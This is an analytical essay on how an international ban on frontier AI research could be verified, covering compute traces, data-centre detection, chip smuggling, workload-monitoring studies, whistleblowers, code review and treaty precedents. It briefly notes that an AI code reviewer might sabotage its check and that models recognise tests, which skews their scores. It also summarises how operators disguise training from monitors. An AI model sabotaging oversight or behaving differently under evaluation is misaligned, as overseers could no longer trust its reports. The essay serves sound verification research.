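A research ban would be easiest to check if banned work had effects that inspectors could observe from outside. Research that leads to a better model usually goes through four stages: an idea, a small experiment, validation at a larger scale, and a full training run. The physical trace grows at each stage, from almost nothing for the idea to the power demand of a city for the full training run.

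| Stage | Example | Hardware and time | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | Notes, discussion, code | A laptop | Nothing distinctive |
| Small experiment | 10²¹ FLOP | 8 H100s for 3.7 days | About 10 kW |
| Validation at scale | 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | 100 to 1,000 H100s for a month | 0.1 to 1.2 MW |
| Full training run | 10²⁶ FLOP | 100,000 H100s for a month | About 120 MW |

The times assume that an H100 calculates with 16-bit numbers and achieves 40% of its rated speed. Eight of them then perform

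8 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second) × 0.4 ≈ 3.17 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second,

so 10²¹ FLOP takes about 315,000 seconds, or 3.7 days. On the more generous assumptions MIRI makes for its unmonitored cluster, it would take a day and a half.

The power figures come from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), which estimates that a data centre with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 MW. That is 1.2 kW per chip, or 9.6 kW for an eight-chip server.

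### The small experiment

About half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue needed no more than 10²¹ FLOP. An experiment of that size uses about 840 kilowatt-hours, roughly what an American home uses in a month. The largest AI data centre on Epoch AI's list in late November 2026, an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, draws 1,037 MW, over 100,000 times as much power as the server running such an experiment.

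Research usually takes many experiments, but running them one after another doesn't increase the power draw. One server could complete about a hundred experiments of this size in a year. Scher calls a cluster of eight H100s "effectively undetectable" and knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster in the world. The idea stage is even harder to detect, since it involves only people and what they write down.

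### Why researchers need larger tests

Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, and Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer of Google all say that many ideas do well in small experiments but scale poorly. Scher cites Dean and Shazeer as saying that researchers need larger experiments to identify the promising directions. A project that skipped larger tests would risk using its one big training run on a method that doesn't work and discarding a better one.

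Validation at scale is therefore the first stage that leaves a sizeable physical trace. It needs a hundred or a thousand chips rather than eight, and somebody has to buy or rent, house and cool them. The negotiators of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty faced a similar problem, and the American side placed the line between research and banned development at field testing, which the other side could observe.

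Validation leaves a large trace only by comparison with the earlier stages. A thousand H100s draw 1.2 MW, and Scher and colleagues are unsure whether inspectors would find a data centre of that size. Researchers who can wait longer for an answer could run the same computation on fewer chips and draw less power. Not every idea needs a test at 10²⁴ FLOP, either. The need for validation makes secret research slower and riskier, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice the research.

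A full training run at the frontier is much easier to detect. The site is large, and its power use rises and falls about once a second as the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that these swings are large enough that data centre and grid operators have to manage them.

### Finding undeclared data centres

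Outsiders can already learn a lot about the biggest sites. Epoch AI lists 96 AI data centres with a combined capacity of 15.1 GW for computing equipment, and estimates their size from satellite images, permits and knowledge of how companies build them. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts one Google site in Nebraska at an estimated 237 MW and the equivalent of 199,000 H100s. It bases these estimates on images of the site, a model of its cooling equipment, regulatory filings, and the availability and efficiency of chips.

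This works better for measuring a known site than for discovering a secret one. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch as saying that some sites are too obscure to appear in the news, rumours or existing databases where its search begins. Epoch adds that the many data centres below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of AI computing. At 1.2 kW per chip, 100 MW would power about 83,000 H100s. Even when Epoch has found a site, its cooling model can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

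Governments have better tools than a research institute. They have their own satellites, and they can intercept communications and recruit informants. Scher also suggests using financial intelligence to look for chip rentals and hiring. Intelligence agencies don't publish the size of the smallest cluster they can find, so outsiders can only guess how much these methods would add. Scher expects AI research to be harder to detect than past secret weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint, and research needs relatively few chips.

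Power records are of limited use for finding medium-sized sites. Scher and Thiergart think that 6 MW, the demand of about 5,500 American homes, is probably too little to help inspectors find a secret data centre. They cite estimates that about 500 data centres worldwide exceeded 10 MW in 2023 and that non-AI work used more than 80% of data centre power in 2024. Inspectors who followed up every large electricity bill would therefore visit many buildings without AI chips, including government sites that no state wants foreigners to enter. Both estimates are old for such a fast-growing industry, but ordinary data centres still exist.

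The trace of a given training run also shrinks with time. Chips perform about 1.6 times as many operations per unit of energy each year, according to the trend that Scher and Thiergart cite. If algorithmic progress also reduces the compute needed threefold a year, the power needed to train a given model in a given time falls by a factor of

3 × 1.6 = 4.8 per year.

A capability that needs a 120 MW site today would need 25 MW after one year, 5 MW after two and about 1 MW after three. With tenfold algorithmic progress a year, it would need less than 0.5 MW after two years. MIRI's draft would slow this decline by restricting chip design, but its research ban would still have to limit algorithmic progress, and inspectors are trying to verify that limit.

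Electricity use is already an imprecise measure of computing power because chips differ in efficiency. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 has about 36% more computing power than New Carlisle, even though it draws less electricity.

### Tracking chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking AI chips from the factory onwards rather than relying on finding data centres. Fewer than 20 factories make the relevant chips, so inspectors could count the chips there and follow them to their owners. The chips are also closer to what an agreement would regulate, whereas most of the equipment in an ordinary data centre is irrelevant to it.

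This approach would work best for chips made after the agreement. Many existing chips have changed hands without an official record, including those smuggled into China despite US export controls. *Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, April 2026) estimated that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median is about 3% of the world's stock of AI computing and a third of China's.

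Epoch combined two estimates. For the first, it counted chips that prosecutors and journalists say were diverted or missing, then adjusted for false allegations and undiscovered cases, which gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents. For the second, it multiplied the estimated number of sellers in China by how many chips each might sell, which gave a median of about 700,000.

Both depend on guesses about what investigators missed. Epoch assumes they detected between 10% and 80% of the diverted computing power, with a median of about 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Courts have not yet tested most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Still, the known cases add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, so even the low end of the estimate is a large amount of hardware.

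The cases also suggest that large diversions are more likely to come to light than small ones. Two cases account for almost 90% of the known total. In the larger, US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. One broker's order for 2,400 chips was large enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia. But reporters found more than 70 sellers in China, many handling only dozens of chips a month, and most of those sales don't appear as separate cases in Epoch's count.

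Customs statistics can reveal large shipments of chips after they have happened. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but it doesn't show who has them or where they are.

An agreement that included China might account for chips better than export controls do. Selling these chips isn't illegal inside China, so the Chinese government has had little reason to help American investigators. As a member, it would have to declare the chips, including those that American officials had lost track of. The United States would then have to decide whether the declaration was complete, and Epoch's range for the number of smuggled chips alone spans 1.3 million H100-equivalents.

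That uncertainty matters more for research than for frontier training. The low estimate of 290,000 chips would fill more than 36,000 eight-chip servers. If China declared 99% of the chips, the remaining 2,900 would be too few to match today's largest sites but more than enough for validation at scale.

### What a declared chip is doing

Once inspectors know where a chip is, they still need to know what it is doing. Training and ordinary use leave different traces because they require different operations. When a model answers a question, the chip runs data through it in one direction, called a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. The chip then updates the parameters. According to *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp,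 2026), this update is the clearest sign of training. During the update, the chip mainly moves data to and from memory, so its power draw briefly dips.

When many chips train one model together, they have to exchange results at every step, which produces a regular pattern of network traffic. Traffic from a service that answers users' questions is less regular, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

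Researchers have tested several ways of using these differences. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used counters built into Nvidia chips to record power, temperature, memory use, clock speeds and data transfers once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. They used the readings to build a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, to recognise when a chip was training a model. The readings don't reveal the model's parameters or data, so a company could share them without giving away trade secrets.

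The operator could undermine this approach by reporting false values, because it controls the software that reads the counters. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume tamper-resistant hardware, which would have to protect the readings until they reach the inspector. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores timing and memory measurements that could indicate how much a chip is working even when inspectors trust neither the chip nor the computer it sits in.

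An inspector could measure the electricity supply instead of using the counters. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a sensor around the power cables of one H200, a successor to the H100, and made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI activity. Kimpson and colleagues used simulated power data to study a single meter for a whole data centre. Their method tracks the power use of a large training run, which rises and falls about once a second, even as that rate drifts.

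The most recent study, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), instead recorded the current a chip draws when idle or serving a model, then looked for readings that didn't match. An inspector can set this up without examples of hidden training, though some are useful for checking that the monitor works.

| Study | Measurement | Ordinary work | Training the operator tries to disguise |
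|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Counters inside the chip | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detected in the hardest unfamiliar cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current to one chip | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected in the hardest unfamiliar case, at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Power of a whole site, simulated | At least 96% of large training runs detected in five minutes | At least 87% of runs detected over a day |
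| Kimpson | Current to one chip, compared with declared work | At least 99.9% of training detected | At least 99.9% detected |

These percentages are not directly comparable because each study used different workloads and disguises. Kimpson's result, which looks best, comes from one chip and one very small model, and it leaves out the type of disguise that worked best in the two earlier studies of individual chips. In small-scale tests, the disguise that worked against the whole-site meter increased the compute needed to train an equally good model by 93–267%.

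False alarms may be a bigger practical problem. Kimpson's monitor raised one in 8.8 hours of declared work on a single chip. At that rate, a cluster of 1,000 chips would produce about 110 an hour. The rate for a busy cluster could be quite different, because the test chip was busy for only half an hour of that time.

The inspector also has to make the initial recordings properly. If the operator runs training during them, the monitor can learn to treat training as normal and then miss it without giving any warning. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and later test the monitor with training they run themselves.

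None of these methods measures research directly, and power readings are also a poor guide to how much computation was done. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) finds that power readings alone put only a weak limit on hidden computation, but that the limit becomes much tighter if inspectors can rerun the declared work.

### Telling banned experiments from permitted ones

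A monitor that recognises training would be very useful at a data centre that may only run existing models, because any training there would break the rules. It would be less useful at a research laboratory. MIRI's draft would leave many small training runs legal, so an inspector would have to distinguish permitted training from banned training, even though both use forward passes, backward passes and weight updates.

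Suppose two researchers train the same small language model, one on an old collection of text and the other on an improved collection. A ban that covers data might prohibit the second experiment. But the researchers' chips perform the same operations on the same amount of text, so their power, memory and network use should look almost identical. A new optimizer might change how the update step appears in the trace, but the trace wouldn't show whether the optimizer was an important advance, a failed idea or a method published years ago.

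Some restricted research might not involve training. For example, a developer could use an existing model to write better training data. This is ordinary use of the model, so a monitor that looks for training would correctly find none and classify the work as permitted.

According to Scher, if an agreement banned all new training, inspectors could concentrate on telling training from ordinary use. He thinks most realistic definitions of restricted research would be harder to enforce by classifying chip activity. But a ban on all training would also stop harmless work, including training small models for medicine and climate science.

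Kimpson's approach doesn't solve this problem, because an alarm means only that the chip did something its operator hadn't declared. The monitor gives similar scores to hidden training and undeclared non-AI work. It even raises an alarm when a chip runs the computations for training but discards every update, so no model improves. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which calls for an investigation but doesn't prove a violation.

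The approach also requires the operator to declare every kind of work in advance. When Kimpson left out recordings of a model reading prompts, the monitor flagged all of that work as suspicious, although it was a normal part of the service. A company that serves a few approved models could probably provide a complete set of recordings. Researchers constantly try new things, so their laboratory would either set off the monitor much of the time or need a declaration so broad that it also covered banned work.

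Monitoring is also weakest for small experiments. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several chips, partly because of the traffic between the chips. Their worst results all came from single chips. In the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, small training runs are part of the normal background whether or not the site is breaking the rules. Their method is designed to flag one dominant run, not a researcher testing an idea on eight chips.

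Limits on connection speed, which are meant to stop chips from training large models, have a similar gap. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. But 128 H100s could perform 10²¹ FLOP in five and a half hours, so one isolated group could run several small experiments a day. Inspectors would have to examine the code or question the researchers to find out whether any experiment broke the rules.

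## How could compliance be checked without a physical trace?

A small research project may leave nothing for a satellite or a power meter to detect, but some people know about it, it produces code and notes, and somebody will eventually want to use the results. Scher's 2026 paper on verifying research restrictions looks for checks that use this kind of evidence. Scher presents it as early work, and it lists options without offering a tested system.

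*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that governments could probably verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Scher is less sure about verifying limits on research, and sees reasons for both optimism and pessimism.

### Scher's catalogue

Scher considers three kinds of violator. The first is a secret state project that inspectors may not know exists, with excellent security and perhaps its own hidden data centres. The second is an established AI company, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, that inspectors know about and that generally obeys the law. The third is a rogue academic or small group with few resources and perhaps ideological motives. Scher expects such people to make progress slowly, or through an entirely new approach to AI, if at all.

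The 28 mechanisms fall into four groups:

- Eight would find or deter covert projects. They include whistleblower channels, interviews, search warrants and sting operations, in which officers pose as recruiters for a banned project.
- Twelve would monitor organisations that have to declare themselves to inspectors, for example because their legal work is close to banned research. They include resident auditors, code review and advance review of research plans.
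- Five would check what declared chips are doing, such as which models they run and which training methods they use.
- Three would keep dangerous models and knowledge from spreading, for example by making companies protect their algorithms better.

Five of the 28 aren't verification in the usual sense. For instance, a president could warn officials that taking part in a secret AI project is a serious offence, even under orders. That might make such projects less likely, but it would give inspectors no information about them.

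Six mechanisms matter most for a research ban.

| Check | Evidence | Who collects it | Violator most likely to be caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower channels | Reports from insiders | The treaty's technical body or a foreign government | State project, company |
| Intelligence on known researchers | Messages, payments, job changes | National intelligence agencies | State project, rogue academic |
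| Interviews and short-notice inspections | Answers, files, equipment | International inspectors | State project, company |
| Automated code review | Code, experiment logs, documents | An AI system that inspectors trust | Company |
| Review of training on monitored clusters | Training code and methods | Inspectors, with automated tools | Company, or a state project that borrows a declared cluster |
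| Tests for unexplained capability gains | Models' test scores | Independent evaluators | Company |

### Whistleblowers

Scher models whistleblower rewards on a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that pays 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. A secret state project would produce no fine to share, so member states would have to fund the rewards themselves. Scher and colleagues warn that a government might see such payments as bribing its citizens to betray their country. Their draft would also forbid retaliation, require states to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and void non-disclosure agreements that prevent people from reporting violations.

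A whistleblowing channel is useless if the employer can see who uses it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest that employers regularly send relevant staff to a building that the inspectors control. Every visit would last the same time, so the employer couldn't tell who had spoken to inspectors at length. During the visit, an employee could privately read what the employer had declared about her own work and say whether it was true, so she might expose a violation that she didn't know about. If the employer sent impostors, inspectors could test whether they had the knowledge their jobs required, and each impostor would be another person who could expose the deception.

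The chance of a report depends heavily on the size of the project. If each of n people has an independent chance p of reporting it in a given year, then

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The values of p below are invented, since nobody knows the real ones.

| People who know | p = 1% a year | p = 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 50 | 39% | 5% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% |

Developing a frontier model has typically involved hundreds of people. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to GPT-4, excluding the Microsoft staff who helped, and 529 to Llama 3. But their analysis concerns projects that use thousands of chips for months. A research ban would also have to cover ten people with a single server, and a state could choose them for loyalty, keep them under surveillance and tell each of them as little as possible. Baker and colleagues admit that these measures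 might defeat a whistleblower programme, however large the rewards.

The whistleblower protections in MIRI's draft have a weakness. The technical body must protect whistleblowers' identities, but it must also pass everything it receives to the United States and China without filtering. If a Chinese engineer reported a secret Chinese project to the technical body, the Chinese government would receive her report. Even with her name removed, the details might identify her if only ten people knew them. The draft would also protect her if she went directly to American officials, but she would have to reach them safely.

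False reports are easier to deal with. Baker and colleagues suggest paying for a report only when inspectors can confirm it independently. That would discourage people from inventing violations for money, although each false report would still take up inspectors' time.

### Intelligence on known researchers

Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the violator's cooperation by intercepting messages, following payments, recruiting informants and noticing when several prominent researchers leave their jobs for vaguely described new ones. These methods work best against a state project that needs well-known experts. They can also catch a rogue academic, who might publish results or organise meetings for ideological reasons.

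MIRI's draft would add open monitoring of the employment of people who have worked on restricted topics or now work on closely related ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Five include whistleblower protection, but only two include employment monitoring, and both of those come from MIRI's researchers.

Scher and colleagues would leave most intelligence work to national agencies, which have decades of experience. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. They suggest that a small country without good intelligence could rely on the United States and China to watch each other.

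However, a state that accuses its rival may be unwilling to reveal how it knows, and other states may not believe the accusation without proof. The agencies might also watch the wrong people, because their lists would mostly name researchers who became known before the halt, and a covert project could train unknown graduates.

### How many people could advance the frontier?

The case for watching researchers rests on the claim that few people have the necessary skills, "likely only thousands or tens of thousands" according to Scher and colleagues. They started with the contributors that companies name when they announce a model:

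| Model | Named contributors |
|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 1.5 | 1,135 |
| Meta's Llama 3 | 559 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | 470 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 199 |
| Alibaba's Qwen3 | 177 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 | 168 |
| Total | 2,708 |

Some companies, including Anthropic and xAI, don't publish enough detail to count, so Scher and colleagues raised the total to about 5,000 to allow for them and others. They also give figures for wider groups. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, the main AI hardware companies employ around a million, and perhaps tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher's 2026 paper gives tens of thousands as a reasonable overall estimate.

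The figure of 5,000 is a rough estimate of how many people build frontier models, and a less reliable one of how many could improve the methods. Contributor lists include people who prepare data or keep the computers running as well as those who develop new methods, and companies define contributors differently. Baker and colleagues found that only 222 of the Llama 3 contributors they counted were "core" ones. The lists also omit capable outsiders, such as the NanoGPT speedrun entrant who developed Muon.

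Scher and colleagues report a common belief that a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to frontier development. They cite David Luan, who headed Amazon's AGI research lab. He said in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a giant amount of compute to build a frontier model. But using a giant amount of compute well is a different skill from finding methods that need less of it. Under a halt nobody would have that much compute, so the second skill would matter more.

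The count also covers only one point in time. Over a halt of 30 years, most of today's experts would retire. If students were no longer taught the banned methods, the number of experts would fall. But people could still teach themselves from textbooks and papers written before the halt, and inspectors would have to keep finding them.

The cost of interviews depends on how many people they cover. Suppose an interviewer can see 200 people a year, and each person is interviewed once a year. Inspectors would need 25 interviewers for 5,000 people, 350 for everyone who attends the top conferences, and 5,000 for a million hardware workers. Even 350 interviewers would be a modest expense for two large governments, so cost isn't a good reason to limit interviews to company staff.

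### Interviews and short-notice inspections

Interviewers would ask whether a researcher had done banned work since the agreement began. They could question colleagues separately and compare their accounts. The researcher's own government might supervise the interviews to prevent misconduct, but its presence could discourage her from talking. Scher and Thiergart rate interviews and whistleblower programmes as highly feasible, and think states could have both ready in under a year.

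A well-prepared liar can still get through an interview. Scher suggests funding research into better lie detection and using polygraphs to prompt further investigation, even though scientists haven't established that polygraphs are reliable screening tools. Baker and colleagues agree that reliable lie detection would make interviews much more useful, but they don't recommend developing it because governments could abuse it.

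Inspections provide evidence that doesn't depend on a witness's honesty. Research is difficult enough that people write down their ideas and results, so a search of offices and computers may turn up proof of banned work. Scher suggests warrants from an international judge whose appointment the host country has accepted. This would limit both lax policing by the host and speculative searches by its rivals.

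MIRI's draft is weaker on this point than it first appears. A state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. However, each inspection needs the consensus of the executive council, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft models its inspections, gives the accused state no right of refusal. (No member has ever requested such an inspection.)

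Even a prompt inspection might find little, because 24 hours is long enough to erase a disk or send its contents elsewhere, and neither requires a vehicle. The draft also allows at most 20 such inspections a year in each country unless the council changes the limit. That might be enough to follow up good intelligence but is far too few to search for small servers at random.

### Automated code review

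An established company is easier to check because inspectors know where it is and can make cooperation a condition of doing business. Scher proposes that an AI system screen all of the company's code, experiment logs and research documents. The system would report only possible violations, such as a new training algorithm, so human inspectors wouldn't see the company's other secrets.

An AI reviewer could distinguish experiments that look the same from outside, such as training runs that differ only in their data. It would still have to decide whether a new dataset was a banned improvement, and an unclear definition of restricted research would be no clearer to an AI system than to a human.

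Inspectors would also have to make sure that the company submitted all of its code and that the review ran every time. Scher warns that a programmer might write code that tricks the reviewing system, or that the system might be incompetent or try to sabotage the check. Even if the company complied in the office, a few employees could work on a banned idea at home. Scher therefore lists resident auditors, monitoring software on work computers and, if that isn't enough, secure workplaces without personal devices.

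False alarms could overwhelm the human inspectors. Suppose a laboratory makes 10,000 changes to its code each week, and the reviewer wrongly flags 1% of them. Inspectors would get 100 false alarms a week from that laboratory alone. If only one change in 10,000 were a violation, they would find about one violation for every hundred false alarms. They could reduce the number of false alarms by requiring researchers to register their plans in advance, which would make unplanned work stand out. Registration would also make it harder for a violator to claim that a breach was accidental.

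### Why it helps to review large training runs

Inspectors may never find the server where someone tests a new method, but they can make the method less useful. Scher suggests that anyone who trains on a monitored cluster should submit all their code to inspectors, who would check that every method was either known before the agreement or irrelevant to frontier AI. The list of approved methods in MIRI's draft works in a similar way.

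Suppose a covert project has 16 H100s and wants to test whether its new method works at 10²³ FLOP. At the performance MIRI assumes, the test would take about two and a half months on those chips and 28 hours on 1,000 monitored H100s. Ten such tests would take two years on the small cluster and 12 days on the large one. If inspectors can recognise the new method, the project has to run the tests on its own chips or skip them and risk relying on a method that fails at scale.

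The review can also keep the method out of the final training run, though the benefit depends on the legal limit. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁷ FLOP with known methods, and an agreement allows training runs of up to 10²⁶ FLOP. A secret method that cuts the requirement tenfold would be enough if the project could use it in a legal run. If the review prevented that, and the project had only its 16 H100s for a year, it would need a 2,000-fold cut. At tenfold progress a year, the review would add a delay of 2.3 years. Under MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a legal run would itself need a 1,000-fold cut, so the added delay would be less than four months. The main value of the review in MIRI's draft is therefore to make tests slower.

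The check fails if the project has a large hidden cluster, because inspectors can review only the training they know about. A violator might also disguise a new method as an old one, or put the improvement into the data. Scher says methods of proving which data a developer used need more research, and that improvements in data could be hard to define and detect.

A state could also develop methods in secret, leave the agreement, and use them openly on all of its clusters the next day. Scher and colleagues rely on enforcement for open violations, from sanctions to military action as a last resort. Reviewing training makes a secret method less useful while the agreement lasts, but the state keeps the method.

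### Tests for unexplained capability gains

If a halt worked, nobody would use more compute or better methods, so new models should stop improving. If independent evaluators found that a company's latest model was much better than its declared training could explain, that would suggest a violation. The test requires little knowledge of how the company works, which makes it useful if governments won't accept more intrusive checks. It can't catch a project that never shows its model to anyone.

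Testing models' abilities is also too imprecise to prove a violation. Developers can't reliably predict how a model's abilities will depend on its training, and Scher notes that models increasingly recognise tests, which makes their scores less trustworthy. Scores can also rise for innocent reasons, such as a new way of prompting that makes an old model perform much better, an example given by Scher and colleagues.

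In their benchmark study, Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate that tuning a model for well-known tests could make it look about twice as compute-efficient as it is. A company that secretly doubled its efficiency might therefore look much like one that had only tuned its models for the tests. Secret benchmarks would help, but a series of small gains could still be mistaken for noise.

### How good must the checks be?

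Some research would continue whatever inspectors did, and how long a compute threshold stays effective depends on how much. Scher guesses that criminalising frontier research would reduce the effort to about 1–10% of its former level, because most people and companies obey the law, investors would withdraw, and the work would probably become socially unacceptable. He gives no calculation, calls the figure speculative and says that it depends on credible enforcement. Because the estimate assumes that researchers expect to be caught, it can't show that weak checks would be enough.

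An example shows what such a reduction might achieve. With a 1,000-fold gap and a tenfold fall each year, a threshold lasts three years at full research effort. If effort falls to a fraction e, then

life of the threshold in years = 3 ÷ eᵃ

where a describes how strongly progress depends on effort. With a = 1, the yearly gain in efficiency, measured as a logarithm, is proportional to effort. With a = 0.5, it is proportional to the square root of effort. That would be the case if researchers often duplicate each other's work, so that losing most of them costs less than their numbers suggest. Both values are assumptions for illustration, and neither comes from Scher.

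| Remaining effort | Proportional to effort (a = 1) | Proportional to its square root (a = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 years | 3 years |
| 50% | 6 years | 4.2 years |
| 10% | 30 years | 9.5 years |
| 1% | 300 years | 30 years |

A 30-year halt would therefore tolerate research at 10% of current effort under one assumption but only 1% under the other. Scher's range is too wide to show whether a ban would last for decades, even if the true figure lies within it. Halving effort, which might be all that a poorly enforced ban achieved, would add only one to three years.

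Total effort is also a crude measure, because progress depends on who continues the research and how they are organised. Ten per cent of 5,000 researchers is 500 people, slightly more than OpenAI named as contributors to GPT-5. They would probably achieve much less in fifty hidden groups that couldn't share results than in one state project. A state could also recruit the best researchers, in which case the quality of the remaining work would fall less than the number of people doing it.

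In a post about covert projects, MIRI argues that its agreement would make large ones hard to hide, because a project of 500 people would give inspectors many chances to hear about it. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could work on a completely different approach to AI, and a breakthrough of that kind might need far less compute than expected from the trend.

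In its modelling, the IAEA aims for about a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025). To have the same chance of catching a covert AI project before it succeeded, inspectors would need a 54% chance of detecting it each year if the project took three years, but only 22% if it took nine and a half. Checks that slow secret research therefore also give inspectors more time to find it.

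Several weak checks could add up to a strong one. If three independent checks each had a 23% chance of finding a project in a given year, there would be a 54% chance that at least one found it. Baker and colleagues describe whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence as largely independent layers. But all three work better when more people know about the project, so a state could weaken them all by entrusting the work to ten loyal researchers. As AI systems take over more research, a covert project will need fewer people.

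## How have earlier treaties dealt with research?

Negotiators have rarely banned research itself. In their 1972 treaty on missile defences, the United States and the Soviet Union banned the first step after research that each could see the other take. The Biological Weapons Convention of the same year also bans only steps after research, but outsiders could not see the first of them. The exception is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which banned some design work that a scientist could do on a computer. Its parties soon disagreed about whether anyone could check compliance with that ban.

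| Agreement | Position of research | Earliest banned step | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Legal in the laboratory | Field testing of a prototype | Satellites and other observation from outside |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Not mentioned | Developing agents for weapons | No inspectors |
| Iran nuclear deal, Section T, 2015 | Some design work banned | Simulating a nuclear explosive on a computer | Inspections on suspicion |
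| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Peaceful research protected | Manufacturing a weapon | Inspectors who account for nuclear material |

### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system shoots down incoming missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union limited these systems largely because they expected a defence on one side to lead the other to build more missiles to overcome it. According to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, each country could keep a single site with 100 interceptors. In Article V of the treaty, they agreed not to "develop, test, or deploy" systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. The National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* notes an exception for research and development on land-based lasers.

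The treaty didn't define "develop". Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate in 1972 that the ban applied once a prototype or breadboard model (a rough working version) left the laboratory for field testing. Verification was an important reason for drawing the line there. Neither side had a right to inspect the other, so both relied on "national technical means", such as satellites and radars, which couldn't detect work inside a laboratory. Krepon describes the treaty and a companion agreement on missiles as the first arms control agreements to protect monitoring satellites.

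According to NTI, the parties to the treaty promised not to give other countries blueprints or technical descriptions of banned systems. An American laboratory could study a space-based interceptor, for example, but could not send the design to an ally.

Allowing laboratory research but banning field testing makes sense if nobody can build a working system without going through visible steps. A national missile defence would have needed tests, large radars and many interceptors, which take years to build, so the other side would have had time to respond. An AI agreement could similarly allow small experiments and start its ban at validation at scale. But this would give less warning, because a project could go from validation to a full training run within months, and as compute requirements fell, a hidden cluster might be enough for both.

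### The dispute of the 1980s

In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to defend the whole country against missiles, partly from space. Two years later his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed the development and testing of defences based on new physical concepts.

This "broad" reading depended on the wording of Article II, which defines an ABM system as one that counters missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. On the broad reading, the ban in Article V covered only those 1972 technologies, so the United States could test a laser in space, though not deploy it. Harbour (1989), in *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative*, rejected this partly because the comma before "currently" makes the list a description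 of the systems that existed in 1972, not a limit on the definition. A statement agreed alongside the treaty also referred to future ABM systems based on "other physical principles", so the term "ABM system" had to include them.

Irish (1986), in *SDI and the ABM Treaty*, found the definition more ambiguous and suggested clearer wordings the negotiators could have used. He still thought that the main text alone probably supported the narrow reading, because a permanent treaty meant to end an arms race could hardly leave out new technology. Senate staff took the opposite view in *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, calling the broad reading vital to deploying SDI.

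The Reagan administration declared the broad reading legally correct but promised to keep to the narrow one. Congress refused to fund tests that went beyond the narrow reading, and the Clinton administration formally returned to it in 1993. This dispute arose even though experts had negotiated the treaty for two and a half years and its text was only four pages long. The terms in MIRI's draft are vaguer and would be much easier to dispute.

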